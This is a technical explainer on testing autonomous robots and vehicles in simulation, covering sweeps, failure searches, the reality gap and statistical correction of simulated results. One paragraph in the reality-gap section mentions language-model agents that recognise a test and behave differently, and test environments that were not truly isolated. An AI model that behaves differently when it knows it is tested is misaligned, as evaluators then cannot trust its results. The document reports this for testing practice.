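| Number of encounters | Near collisions with TCAS | Near collisions with ACAS X |
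|---|---|---|
| 5,956,128 | 0.022% | 0.017% |
| 75,173,906 | 0.044% | 0.036% |
| 100,000 | 4.1% | 1.9% |

The rate for ACAS X differs by a factor of more than 100 across the three sets, but the newer system does better than the older one in all of them. A sweep can therefore help choose between two versions of a robot even when it can't predict how often either will fail. But if one version were worse in sunlight and the other worse in the dark, changing the weights given to those conditions could change which version did better overall.

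Whether coverage is uniform also depends on the scale used. If the developer spreads runs evenly between 1 and 500 lux, fewer than 2% will be below 10 lux, where a thief is most likely to hide. Making each doubling of the light equally likely raises that share to 37%. Grimm and colleagues ask for uniform coverage without discussing scale, so two developers could follow their advice and report different failure shares for the same robot.

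Still, there is a good case for uniform coverage before anyone knows how the robot will be used. Every band gets a reasonable number of runs, and the developer can reweight the same results for a second factory without running new simulations. Sampling conditions only as often as they occur in a dark factory would leave almost no sunny runs to reweight.

### Hunting for failures

Most runs in a uniform sweep test conditions the robot handles well. Search-based testing instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose which conditions to try next. This requires a fitness function, which gives each test input a score (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025). For the patrol robot, the score could be the share of a thief's visit during which the robot fails to detect him.

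A genetic algorithm might start with 50 random burglaries and keep the ones with the highest scores. It then combines their conditions, such as the light level from one and the walking speed from another, changes a few values at random, and runs the new set. After several rounds, most of the burglaries will be close to conditions in which the robot performs poorly. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) also describes Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next run. The paper warns that this method's performance can drop sharply when the requirement is complex and the score doesn't vary smoothly.

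Several studies have compared such searches with random testing. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search for combinations of disturbances that do the most harm while changing the input least. Methods score higher the earlier they find these combinations. In a case with many different combinations to find, the search scored 0.704, a simpler search that moved to the best neighbouring combination scored 0.557, and testing in random order scored 0.510. A random order should score about 0.5 on any system, because it finds the combinations at a steady rate until it has tried everything.

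*Dynasto* (2026) compares methods by the number of different valid failures they find in two driving systems on a fixed budget. A genetic search consistently found more than random actions did, with a large effect size. In *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, Hickey and Vlahopoulos used a genetic algorithm to disturb the satellite positioning of a vehicle in a simulated convoy. They report that it found many more failing conditions than random disturbances did, including offsets as small as 1.1 metres combined with a drift of 0.1 metres per second.

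Choosing tests to cover new situations may be only slightly better at finding faults than choosing them at random. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compared random maps with maps chosen to add new types of situation. The guided method generated 20,000 candidate maps, discarded those that added no new types, and ran the rest with each of seven deliberate faults in the car's software. With the same computing time and no selection step, the random method ran 218 maps on average. It covered 36% of the situation types but was almost as good at finding the faults. Selecting tests takes time that could be used to run more of them, so guidance is most useful when each simulation is slow or failures are rare.

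Searches can also return trivial failures. For example, if a simulated thief can enter and leave by the same door within a second, no robot can catch him, and a search will soon return that case. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation* avoids finding unavoidable collisions by searching for "glancing" cases, in which a simulated car only just hits or misses something. Its scenario had 16 variable conditions, 13 of them discrete, such as the colours and models of parked cars. Its pairwise array covered all 2,562 pairs of values in 47 runs, whereas a full grid would have had 31 billion combinations.

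The researchers tried three strategies, with 20 trials of 200 runs each. Purely random runs were the worst at getting close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Starting with the array and then randomly varying the best cases did better. The best strategy was to start with the array and then use simulated annealing, a search that mostly moves towards better scores but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. This ranking comes from a single street scene with a simple controller, but it supports using an array to choose discrete values and a search to refine continuous ones.

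### Likely failures and rare ones

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. The 2018 aircraft study used it on a prototype of ACAS X, treating the simulated pilots' random manoeuvres as moves in a game. A run earns a large bonus if it ends in a near collision. Otherwise, it loses more points the further apart the aircraft stayed. Every run also loses points at each step for improbable manoeuvres. The algorithm favours moves that led to high scores but still tests moves it has seldom tried.

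The researchers used the algorithm to simulate 100 realistic encounters between two aircraft, 2,000 times each. It found a near collision in 18 of the 100. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the warning, so the instruction to climb or descend increased the risk of collision. A search with three aircraft found encounters in which each aircraft received conflicting messages from the others and all three climbed at the same rate. The system's developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

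Finding a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters doesn't mean the risk is 18%. In ordinary simulations based on the same model of air traffic, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017% of encounters, about a thousandth as often. The other 82 encounters aren't necessarily safe either, since the search might have missed a near collision.

Importance sampling can estimate a low failure rate with far fewer runs. Suppose one burglary in a thousand involves a thief crouching beside a running forklift, and the robot misses 10% of those thieves and no others. The true miss rate is 0.01%, so 10,000 ordinary runs would contain one miss on average. If the developer instead places the thief by the forklift in half of the runs, there will be about 500 misses. Each gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

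500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.01%

The answer is the same, but its standard error is now about 4% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to match that precision.

The developer has to know roughly which conditions cause failures before the test, or find out during it. Elimelech and colleagues mention the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly adjusts the sampling towards the conditions that gave the worst results. If the sampling concentrates on forklifts and includes no runs in moonlight, the test will miss every failure in moonlight, and the resulting interval may still be narrow. The developer should therefore reserve some runs for the rest of the range.

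Zhong and colleagues sort driving studies by what the testers wanted to find, such as a first failure, the most severe failure, a failure rate or a boundary. The same approach works for choosing a method for the patrol robot.

| What the developer wants to know | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Does any pair of listed values cause a failure? | Pairwise array |
| How much of the range fails, and where? | Uniform sweep |
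| How often will the robot fail in this factory? | Reweighted sweep, or importance sampling if failures are rare |
| Can the robot fail, and how badly? | Search-based testing |
| What is the most likely way for it to fail? | Adaptive stress testing |
| Where do passes turn into failures? | Search for glancing cases |

None of these methods proves that the robot is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) points out that failure estimates and stress tests don't necessarily include every possible scenario. A uniform sweep is still the natural starting point for checking the procurer's criteria, because the failures found by a search can't show whether the robot detects 80% of intruders.

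### Mapping the failing region

After the sweep, the developer can compare the conditions of the failed runs with those of the passed ones. If 45 of 60 failures involve a thief crouching in dim light, the next step is a second, denser sweep of that region and its surroundings. To find the region's edge, the developer can repeatedly halve the interval between a pass and a failure. If the robot passes at 100 lux and fails at 20, the next test is at 60, and three more halvings locate the edge to within 5 lux. Because the errors are random, each test needs many repeats.

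If behaviour changes smoothly, the developer can also fit a curved surface to a small number of well-placed runs. Cheney and King did this for simulated drones searching for targets in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). They used a face-centred design, which for three conditions tests the eight corners of a cube, the centres of its six faces and its own centre. They then searched the fitted surface for settings that best balanced area searched, targets detected and accuracy. However, the surface would not have shown a small pocket of failures between those 15 points. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses a search algorithm called MapElites, which looks for informative tests across the whole range instead of only around the worst one.

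Some apparent weak spots will be flukes. If the developer calculates a 95% interval for each of 108 combinations of conditions, about five intervals will miss the true value by chance. The developer should rerun any combination that looks weak and judge it only on the new runs.

### Judging the success criteria

The detection rate needs a confidence interval, as the component error rates did. If the robot detects 820 intruders in 1,000 simulated burglaries, the 95% interval runs from 79.5% to 84.3%, so the test doesn't show that the robot meets the 80% target. If it detects 1,640 in 2,000, the interval runs from 80.3% to 83.6%, and the robot passes in simulation.

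False alarms need a similar calculation. If the procurer allows an average of one false alarm in 100 patrols, then by the rule of three the developer needs 300 simulated patrols with no false alarms. If there is one false alarm, the developer needs about 475 patrols, and if there are two, about 630. The developer should set the number of patrols beforehand, because a developer who keeps adding patrols until the result looks good will pass some robots that should fail.

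More runs can't reduce the uncertainty in the component error rates the developer put into the simulation. If tests with volunteers leave the detector's miss rate somewhere between 1% and 7%, a million simulated patrols at 2% will show precisely how the robot performs at that rate, but the real rate may be different. The developer should repeat the sweep with 7%. If the robot still passes, the uncertainty doesn't matter for this criterion.

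The average over a uniform sweep also depends on which conditions the range includes. A robot that detects 70% of intruders fails the test. If the developer adds small, empty rooms in which it detects every intruder, and these make up 40% of the new range, the average rises to 82% even though the robot hasn't improved. Grimm and colleagues don't say whether their 80% refers to the whole range, to burglaries as they occur in practice, or to each kind of burglary separately. The procurer should decide this before the tests and ask for separate results in the hardest conditions.

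### Keeping the failures

When the developer adds a failure to the regression tests, they should save the conditions, the software version and the random seed so that they can reproduce the failure on that version. The old seed is less useful after the software changes. If the robot now turns left where it used to turn right, the same random numbers will apply to different events, and the failure may disappear even though its cause remains.

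After a fix, the developer should repeat the saved conditions with new seeds. If the robot used to fail in 30% of such runs, it would pass ten in a row only about 3% of the time without a real improvement. The developer should also test nearby conditions, in case the fix works only for the saved case. A fresh sweep is needed too, because a change that helps with crouching thieves may cause new false alarms under other conditions.

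*Adaptive Stress Testing* also describes a search for new weaknesses of this kind. The algorithm runs two versions of a system side by side and looks for cases in which one fails and the other doesn't. In 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 sequences of events in which ACAS X had a near collision and TCAS avoided one, and 39 with the opposite result. Even a clear improvement can therefore introduce new failures, which the developer should also add to the regression tests.

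## Where simulated verdicts go wrong

Suppose the robot passes in simulation by detecting 92% of intruders, but detects only 70% in the real factory, which is too few to pass. The simulated result is then a false pass. A spurious failure is the opposite error. For example, the simulated robot might get stuck between two crates where the real robot drives through.

False passes are usually more dangerous than false failures, because nobody looks for a fault that never showed up. After a false failure, the developer investigates and mostly loses time, though they may also "repair" software that worked. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies of the subject, calls these errors "false confidence" and "false alarms".

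The same simulator can produce both false passes and false failures. A simulated floor with too much grip will let the robot pass a test by stopping in time to avoid a forklift that the real robot would hit. If the simulated infrared images are too noisy, the robot will fail a test by losing intruders whom the real camera would show clearly.

### Where the differences come from

Researchers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real run the reality gap. It affects other robots as well as cars. In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) describes it as a primary obstacle to making robots safe. That work involved drones and ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot whose job resembles the patrol robot's.

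Simulated sensors can differ from real ones in many small ways. For example, a simulated laser scan may contain fewer points than a real one. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) lists this among the possible reasons why its simulated and real tests differed. Error models can also cause false passes if they omit errors that nobody measured.

The simulated machine may also move differently from the real one. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) sent the same commands to a model car and its simulated copy. The simulated car had a turning radius of about 0.98 metres in either direction. The real car's radius was 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that whoever calibrated the simulator used only right turns.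 On a left turn, a patrol robot with the same mismatch could clip a crate that its simulated copy clears.

Simulated people may not react to the robot as real ones do. A thief who keeps walking stays in view longer than one who runs, so the robot may pass too easily. A guard who never steps aside in a narrow aisle may make the robot fail a patrol it would complete in reality.

Timing depends on the computer that runs the software. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of companies that test automated vehicles, includes a senior engineer's account of trained models that behave differently after developers compress them to fit a vehicle's computer. A difference in processing speed alone can also change a verdict. Suppose a thief running at 3 metres per second crosses a one-metre gap between crates in a third of a second. A workstation that processes ten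 images a second will process about three of him, but the robot's own computer, at three images a second, will process only one. If the detector misses him in 20% of images, independently, the simulated robot fails to detect him 0.8% of the time (0.2³) and the real robot 20%.

Bugs in the simulator can also produce wrong verdicts. If the simulator stops checking for collisions with crates that have moved, the robot can drive through one and still pass. If it sometimes places the thief inside a wall, even a robot that works correctly will fail to find him. Other faults develop gradually. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) describes simulations that became slower and less responsive as the researchers ran more tests, so the order of the tests could have affected the results.

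Software agents built on language models carry out tasks on a computer, and developers test them in simulated workplaces. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently than it would at work, which can produce a false pass even if the simulation is otherwise accurate. In 2026, some test environments that their builders meant to isolate from real systems were not isolated, so an agent's actions in them could have real consequences.

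### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont and colleagues built a simulated copy of part of GoMentum Station, a vehicle test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. Their car, a Lincoln MKZ, ran an older version of the Apollo driving software. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far he walked before hesitating and how long he hesitated. The car failed if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's. That distance allows for the 2.1 metres between the car's centre and its front bumper.

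The simulated car failed in 2% of 1,294 cases. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy pedestrian along a straight line.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Runs in which the real car failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, but similar cases failed | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, as did similar cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The real car passed in three of the eight runs of cases that had failed in simulation, a spurious failure rate of 38%. It failed in one of the 15 runs of cases that had passed in simulation, a false pass rate of 7%. In that run it came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Because there were so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, from about 9% to 76% for spurious failures and from 0.2% to 32% for false passes. Even these intervals assume that repeated runs of the same case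 are independent.

A false pass rate of 7% matters because the simulated car passed nearly every case. If both rates held for all 1,294 cases, one real run of each would produce about 16 failures among the 26 cases that failed in simulation and about 85 among the 1,268 that passed. About five out of six real failures would come from the cases that passed. That share is probably an overestimate, because the researchers deliberately took most of their passing cases from near the failures. Still, a developer who investigates only the failures from a large simulated sweep could miss most of the real ones.

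The track runs weren't exact copies of the simulated ones either. The dummy's motor couldn't start automatically at the right moment, so somebody started it by hand at the end of a countdown. In five track runs of a single case, the closest distance between car and dummy ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. To remove the effect of the manual start, the researchers simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timing. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units at the moment they were furthest apart, where one unit is a metre or a second. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by 1 to 4 units. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope correctly.

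Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find out why the real car had failed. In the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that he would walk around the car. In the other four, including the false pass, it alternated between yielding and going first. A car that keeps changing its plan is probably sensitive to small differences in timing, which may explain why a comfortable pass in simulation became a near miss on the track.

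### One model car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco designed the 2025 model car experiment to find out which parts of the gap change the verdict. They tested the car with two driving programs. One was end-to-end, meaning a neural network turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands. The other, a modular program, located obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

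The researchers ran fully simulated tests, fully real tests, and two kinds that combined simulation with reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car moved around the room, but its driving program received simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the program received data from the real sensors with simulated objects added. The table gives the number of failed runs.

| Program and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
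|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, another room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, another room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

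The car failed in 5 of 29 simulated runs and 7 of 29 real ones. These similar totals make the simulation look more accurate than it was, because no combination of program and track produced failures in both. All five simulated failures came from a single combination, and all seven real failures came from others. Calculated in the same way as for the track tests, the false pass rate was 29% (7 of 24 real runs) and the spurious failure rate was 100% (5 of 5).

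The end-to-end program was trained on real camera images and performed poorly on simulated ones. On a scale where identical images score 1, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 for similarity to the real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. In the other room, the unfamiliar background probably made the program perform worse, and the simulation didn't reproduce that effect.

The modular program's failures also came from sensing. When the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the program the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs on the hard track. The simulated car had passed because its sensor data were too clean. Grimm and colleagues' procedure is meant to prevent this kind of false pass. A simulation that reproduced the sensor's measured errors might well have produced some of the failures, but the experiment didn't test this.

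The experiment shows that the same simulator can make one program look worse than it is and another look better. Because it used a model car on indoor tracks, it can't show how often simulated verdicts are wrong for full-sized vehicles. The researchers note that their simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap between simulation and reality, but they expect similar problems with industrial simulators.

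### Runs that differ when repeated

Even a perfect simulator would sometimes give a different result from a real test. Suppose the robot fails 10% of the time in certain conditions, both in reality and in simulation. One simulated run and one real run will then give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Half of these mismatches will look like false passes and half like spurious failures. If the robot fails 50% of the time, the results will differ in half of all pairs. The developer should therefore compare failure rates over repeated runs instead of the results of single runs.

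Some disagreements in the two experiments may also be due to chance. Fremont and colleagues classified each case from a single simulated run. On the track, the real car failed in two of four runs of one failing case and three of four runs of the other, so a second simulation of either case might have given a pass.

Chance is a poor explanation for the end-to-end program's results on the hard track. If the program were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, all five of its failures would occur in the five simulated runs only once in 252 times. The evidence of a difference is weaker for the modular program. With equal failure rates, all four of its failures would occur in the eight real runs about 4% of the time, although the test with true obstacle positions also suggests that the difference was real.

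Even runs with the same random seed can differ. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes, including rounding in calculations, the order in which the simulator handles events, and message delays between programs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) describes repeated tests in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The results varied significantly despite identical starting conditions, especially when road users collided or the computer was heavily loaded.

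Engineers call a test flaky if repeating it unchanged can give a different result. Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, partly because of bugs and the rendering software. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on what counts as a failure, and its dataset excludes them. Excluding flaky tests makes the remaining results easier to reproduce, but it may also remove cases near the boundary between passing and failing, which are often the most informative.

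The software under test can cause flakiness too. In the 2021 study of pedestrian detection, many of the failures researchers found in Apollo were not fully reproducible, mainly because Apollo doesn't always respond the same way to the same input. Fremont and colleagues used a deterministic simulator, so they attribute the differences between their repeated simulations to Apollo or its connection to the simulator. They suggest that widely varying results may reveal software that is too sensitive to small changes. If so, the developer should investigate a flaky test before discarding it.

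Repeating runs doesn't correct a simulator's systematic mistakes, such as a floor with too much grip. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* points out that different simulators can give different results for the same test. Some researchers therefore use several simulators and prioritize tests on which the simulators agree.

### What researchers measure

Few studies report whether simulated and real tests give the same verdict. The 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 235 studies published since 2018 that measure the gap between simulation and reality in automated driving or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) propose or test a way to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Nearly all report some kind of evaluation, but only eight report how often a vehicle passed or failed or how often its automation disengaged.

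The mapping groups most measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, and only three cover all four. A study that measures only sensor data might show that its simulated images have become more realistic without showing whether the simulated car now drives more like the real one.

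A difference between simulation and reality matters to a test only if it changes the machine's behaviour enough to alter the verdict. Suppose the patrol robot must stop within three feet (about 0.9 metres) of a person without touching them. Sharper images of distant crates may not change where it stops. But if the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and its real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, it will stop 0.3 metres further on, using up a third of the available distance.

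One improvement to the model car tests didn't change the verdict. Replacing the simulated car with the real one reduced the differences in its path by more than 90% in most of the movement tests, but the end-to-end program still failed all five runs on the hard track because it was still receiving simulated images. Adding measurements from more families to a study would not necessarily establish how those measurements relate to the verdict, and the mapping doesn't show how many studies establish this.

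Lambertenghi and colleagues call for experiments that run the same tests in simulation and reality and report all four combinations of passing and failing. They also want separate results for routine cases and cases near the boundary, which would keep many easy passes from making a simulator look reliable. Reanalysing existing results is difficult because 188 of the 235 studies report no public code or data. Only seven studies examine how a vehicle estimates its own position, though a patrol robot that is wrong about which aisle it is in could leave part of the factory unchecked.

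The mapping includes only English-language, peer-reviewed publications from one database, so it may miss comparisons that companies have made privately.

### How practitioners choose a simulator

Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. A simulator could be good enough for testing how a vehicle plans its route or controls its speed, yet unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They considered perception especially difficult to simulate, partly because reproducing lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour takes a lot of resources. Newer methods that reconstruct scenes from recordings produce more realistic images, but participants said these methods still don't reproduce materials, reflections and objects that change shape well.

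The companies therefore combine several kinds of test. One participant explained that simulated software tests can be enough for some functions but can't reveal hardware failures or delays, which require tests with physical components. Another warned that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic, and the failures they produce may then be poor evidence about real driving. A system tester described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions, so test teams and suppliers have to investigate them together. None of the participants had an effective general solution.

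These accounts come from a small group, seven of whom the researchers recruited through existing contacts, and the researchers didn't inspect the companies' tests. But the model-car experiment also supports judging a simulator by its purpose. Once the modular program received the obstacles' true positions, the simulated and real cars followed much more similar paths and passed the same tests. The simulator was adequate for testing how the program planned a path around obstacles, even though simulated tests had missed the program's depth-sensing failures.

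For the patrol robot, a simulation with a well-measured error model is suitable for comparing two patrol routes or two alarm rules. It can't show whether a new person detector is better at finding crouching people, because it contains only the old detector's error rates and no images for the new one to process.

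## Checking the simulation against real tests and combining the two

Before relying on simulated verdicts, the developer should state what the simulation is for and how accurate it must be. For the patrol robot, the developer might claim that, under the stated conditions and with the present detector, the simulated share of missed intruders is within five percentage points of the real share. This claim is specific enough to check against real patrols, unlike a claim that the simulator is "realistic".

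### Matched pairs of tests

The best evidence comes from paired runs. The developer draws sets of conditions at random from the stated ranges, stages a burglary with a volunteer under each set, and runs the same burglary in simulation. The door, light, crates, and the volunteer's route and speed should be the same in both runs.

Small mismatches between a real trial and its simulated counterpart can make the comparison unreliable. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) limited these mismatches for a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They copied the real cameras' positions and the table's surface into the simulator and used the same random seed for the control software in both. They also started each simulated trial from 20 points within a two-centimetre square around the real starting point and averaged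 the results, so that a single lucky run couldn't decide the outcome. However, they adjusted the simulated lighting until the robot performed as well as possible, which makes the simulator more likely to overestimate real performance. Matching the lighting to measurements in the real room would be safer.

The developer can compare each pair on sensor output (such as how often the detector found the volunteer), behaviour (such as the robot's path and how close it came to him) and verdict. Agreement on the verdict matters most, because the procurer will accept or reject the robot on that basis. Close agreement on the other two doesn't guarantee it. In the model car experiment, for example, much more realistic movements didn't correct the wrong verdict on the hard track. The other comparisons still help the developer find out why the verdicts differ.

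Visual realism is an especially poor guide with world models, which are neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will see after each action. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that a world model used for testing must also respond correctly to the robot's actions and agree with real outcomes. Sometimes a second model judges whether the simulated robot succeeded. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that errors in either model can cause false passes and false failures. It cites a study that checked a world model against more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a robot's control software.

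### Reading the agreement

Suppose the developer runs 200 pairs, and the robot misses the intruder in 14 of the real burglaries and 8 of the simulated ones. If all 8 simulated failures are among the 14 real ones, the results match in 194 pairs, or 97%. If only 4 coincide, the results match in 186 pairs, or 93%. A simulator that passed the robot in every run would also match the real results in 93% of pairs. When failures are rare, the developer should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulation reproduced, which is 57% in the first case and 29% in the second.

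In both cases, the real robot fails 3 percentage points more often than the simulated one. The 95% interval for this difference is 0.6 to 5.4 points if 8 failures coincide, and −0.6 to 6.6 points if only 4 do. The second interval includes zero, so a developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" for the worse simulator. To support the original claim, the whole interval must be within five points of zero, and neither interval is.

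### Correcting the simulated rate

A simulator that fails this test can still be useful if the developer corrects its results. Suppose the full sweep has 10,000 runs, in which the robot misses 4% of intruders. The corrected estimate is

real failure rate ≈ simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Here the estimate is 4% + (14 − 8) / 200 = 7%.

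The 200 real tests alone also give 7%, because the simulated robot failed at the same rate in the paired runs as in the full sweep. If it had failed in 10 of the 200 paired runs, or 5%, the paired conditions would have been slightly harder than average. The estimate would then be 4% + (14 − 10) / 200 = 6%, because the simulation corrects for an unlucky choice of real tests.

The standard error shows how much it helps:

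standard error = √(variance of the differences / 200 + variance of the simulated results / 10,000)

If 8 failures coincide, 6 differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0291. If only 4 coincide, 10 differences are 1, 4 are −1 and the rest are 0, so their variance is 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691, which is larger than the variance of the real results alone, 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.0651.

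| | Standard error | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 real tests alone | 1.8 points | 3.5% to 10.5% |
| Corrected simulation, 8 failures coincide | 1.2 points | 4.6% to 9.4% |
| Corrected simulation, 4 failures coincide | 1.9 points | 3.3% to 10.7% |

With 8 shared failures, the developer would need about 436 real tests to get the same precision without simulation. With only 4, using the simulation makes the estimate slightly less precise. Running more simulations wouldn't help much in either case, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

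### Giving the simulation less weight

The developer can avoid this loss by using only part of the correction. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a version of the estimator with an adjustable weight *b*, which amounts to

real failure rate ≈ failure rate in the real tests + *b* × (failure rate in the full sweep − failure rate in the paired simulated runs)

A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. For *n* pairs and *k* further simulated runs, the best weight is

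*b* = *k* / (*k* + *n*) × covariance of real and simulated results / variance of simulated results

The weight is about 0.95 with 8 shared failures and 0.44 with 4. With 4 shared failures, the smaller weight reduces the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.7, so even the poor simulator improves the estimate slightly.

The best weight reduces the variance by a fraction *k* / (*k* + *n*) × ρ², where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is therefore at most a quarter. In the example, the correlation is 0.74 with 8 shared failures and 0.34 with 4.

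In theory, the best weight never makes the estimate worse than real tests alone, but the developer has to estimate that weight from the data. One more shared failure would have raised the estimated weight from 0.44 to 0.57, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.31. Luo and colleagues note that choosing the weight and calculating the estimate from the same pairs introduces a very small bias, which using separate data would remove. Similarly, if the developer calibrates the simulator by adjusting the simulated floor until it reproduces the 200 real patrols, the developer can no longer use those patrols to measure how wrong the simulator is elsewhere.

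The pairs must also come from the same conditions as the sweep, in the same proportions. Fremont and colleagues chose most of their passing track cases from near the simulated failures, so using those cases in the formula without reweighting would give a misleading correction. The developer has to reweight both the sweep and the pairs to turn a uniform sweep into a failure rate in use.

Finding no mismatches can make a developer overconfident. If the verdicts agree in all 200 pairs, the correction and its estimated variance are both zero. The formula then gives a standard error of only about 0.2 points for a simulated rate of 4%. But by the rule of three, the real robot could still fail in up to 1.5% of conditions in which the simulated one passes. The method can therefore be used to check the 80% detection target, but not to show that a rare accident happens less than once in 10,000 patrols.

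### Savings in robot and vehicle trials

Researchers have applied two closely related methods to real machines. Luo and colleagues use control variates, in which an easily obtained measurement with a well-known average helps to estimate a correlated one that is harder to obtain. Badithela and colleagues use prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large number of predictions with a few true measurements. The benefit of both methods depends heavily on the correlation between the two sets of values.

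| Real test | Correlation with simulation | Benefit from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Car's distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Robot arm trained to pick up a tomato, tested on other objects | 0.72 | Over 25% of real trials saved |
| Robot arm trained on seven objects, tested on others | 0.59 | Over 20% of real trials saved |
| Four-legged robot's error in following speed commands | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
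| Robot arm trained on seven objects, easier positions only | −0.05 | None |

The car result used 138 real drives, their simulated copies and 781 further simulations. Getting the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. However, the simulator reconstructed each scene from a recording of the real drive, and the measurement was a distance rather than a pass or fail. Rare failures are harder to match in simulation, so the patrol robot's developer shouldn't expect to save nearly as many real tests.

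For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues used 40 of their 200 pairs to train a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the speed command. This increased the total reduction in variance to about 6%. They equate this with 38% more real tests, but that figure appears to leave out the pairs used for training. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, a 6% reduction is equivalent to adding about 13 tests to the 200.

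The last row of the table shows a problem that gets worse as a robot improves. In the easier positions, the arm picked up most objects, so there were few differences between objects for the simulation to predict. A patrol robot that hardly ever misses an intruder would have the same problem.

The extra simulations for the robot arm used objects from a large online library, while the real trials used about 120 objects that the researchers had collected. The researchers removed library objects whose type or shape had no counterpart in the real set, but the two collections could still differ in how hard their objects are to pick up, and the paired trials wouldn't correct for that.

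Badithela and colleagues also warn that with few real tests, a control-variate interval may contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level. To compare the methods, they treated one simulator as reality and calculated the true average from many runs. The control-variate intervals became less reliable as the researchers added simulations. Their own method avoids this by using intervals that are valid for any number of trials, as long as the score has a fixed minimum and maximum. The worked example for the patrol robot has only 14 real failures, so its intervals are approximate too.

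### Using results that have no matching run

Real trials can't always be matched exactly with simulated ones. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) couldn't measure the exact positions of the blocks their robot was stacking without a motion-tracking system, so they couldn't copy each real trial into the simulator. They trained a model to predict from a photograph of the starting scene whether the robot would succeed, first on 5,000 simulated trials and then on 100 real ones. They then applied the model to photographs of another 200 real scenes without running the robot, and used the real trials to correct the model's average error.

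The model must never predict the result of a trial it learned from, because its errors would look too small. The researchers therefore divided the real trials into groups and predicted the results in each group with a model trained on the others. This gave a more precise estimate than real trials alone, whether they used two, four, five or ten groups.

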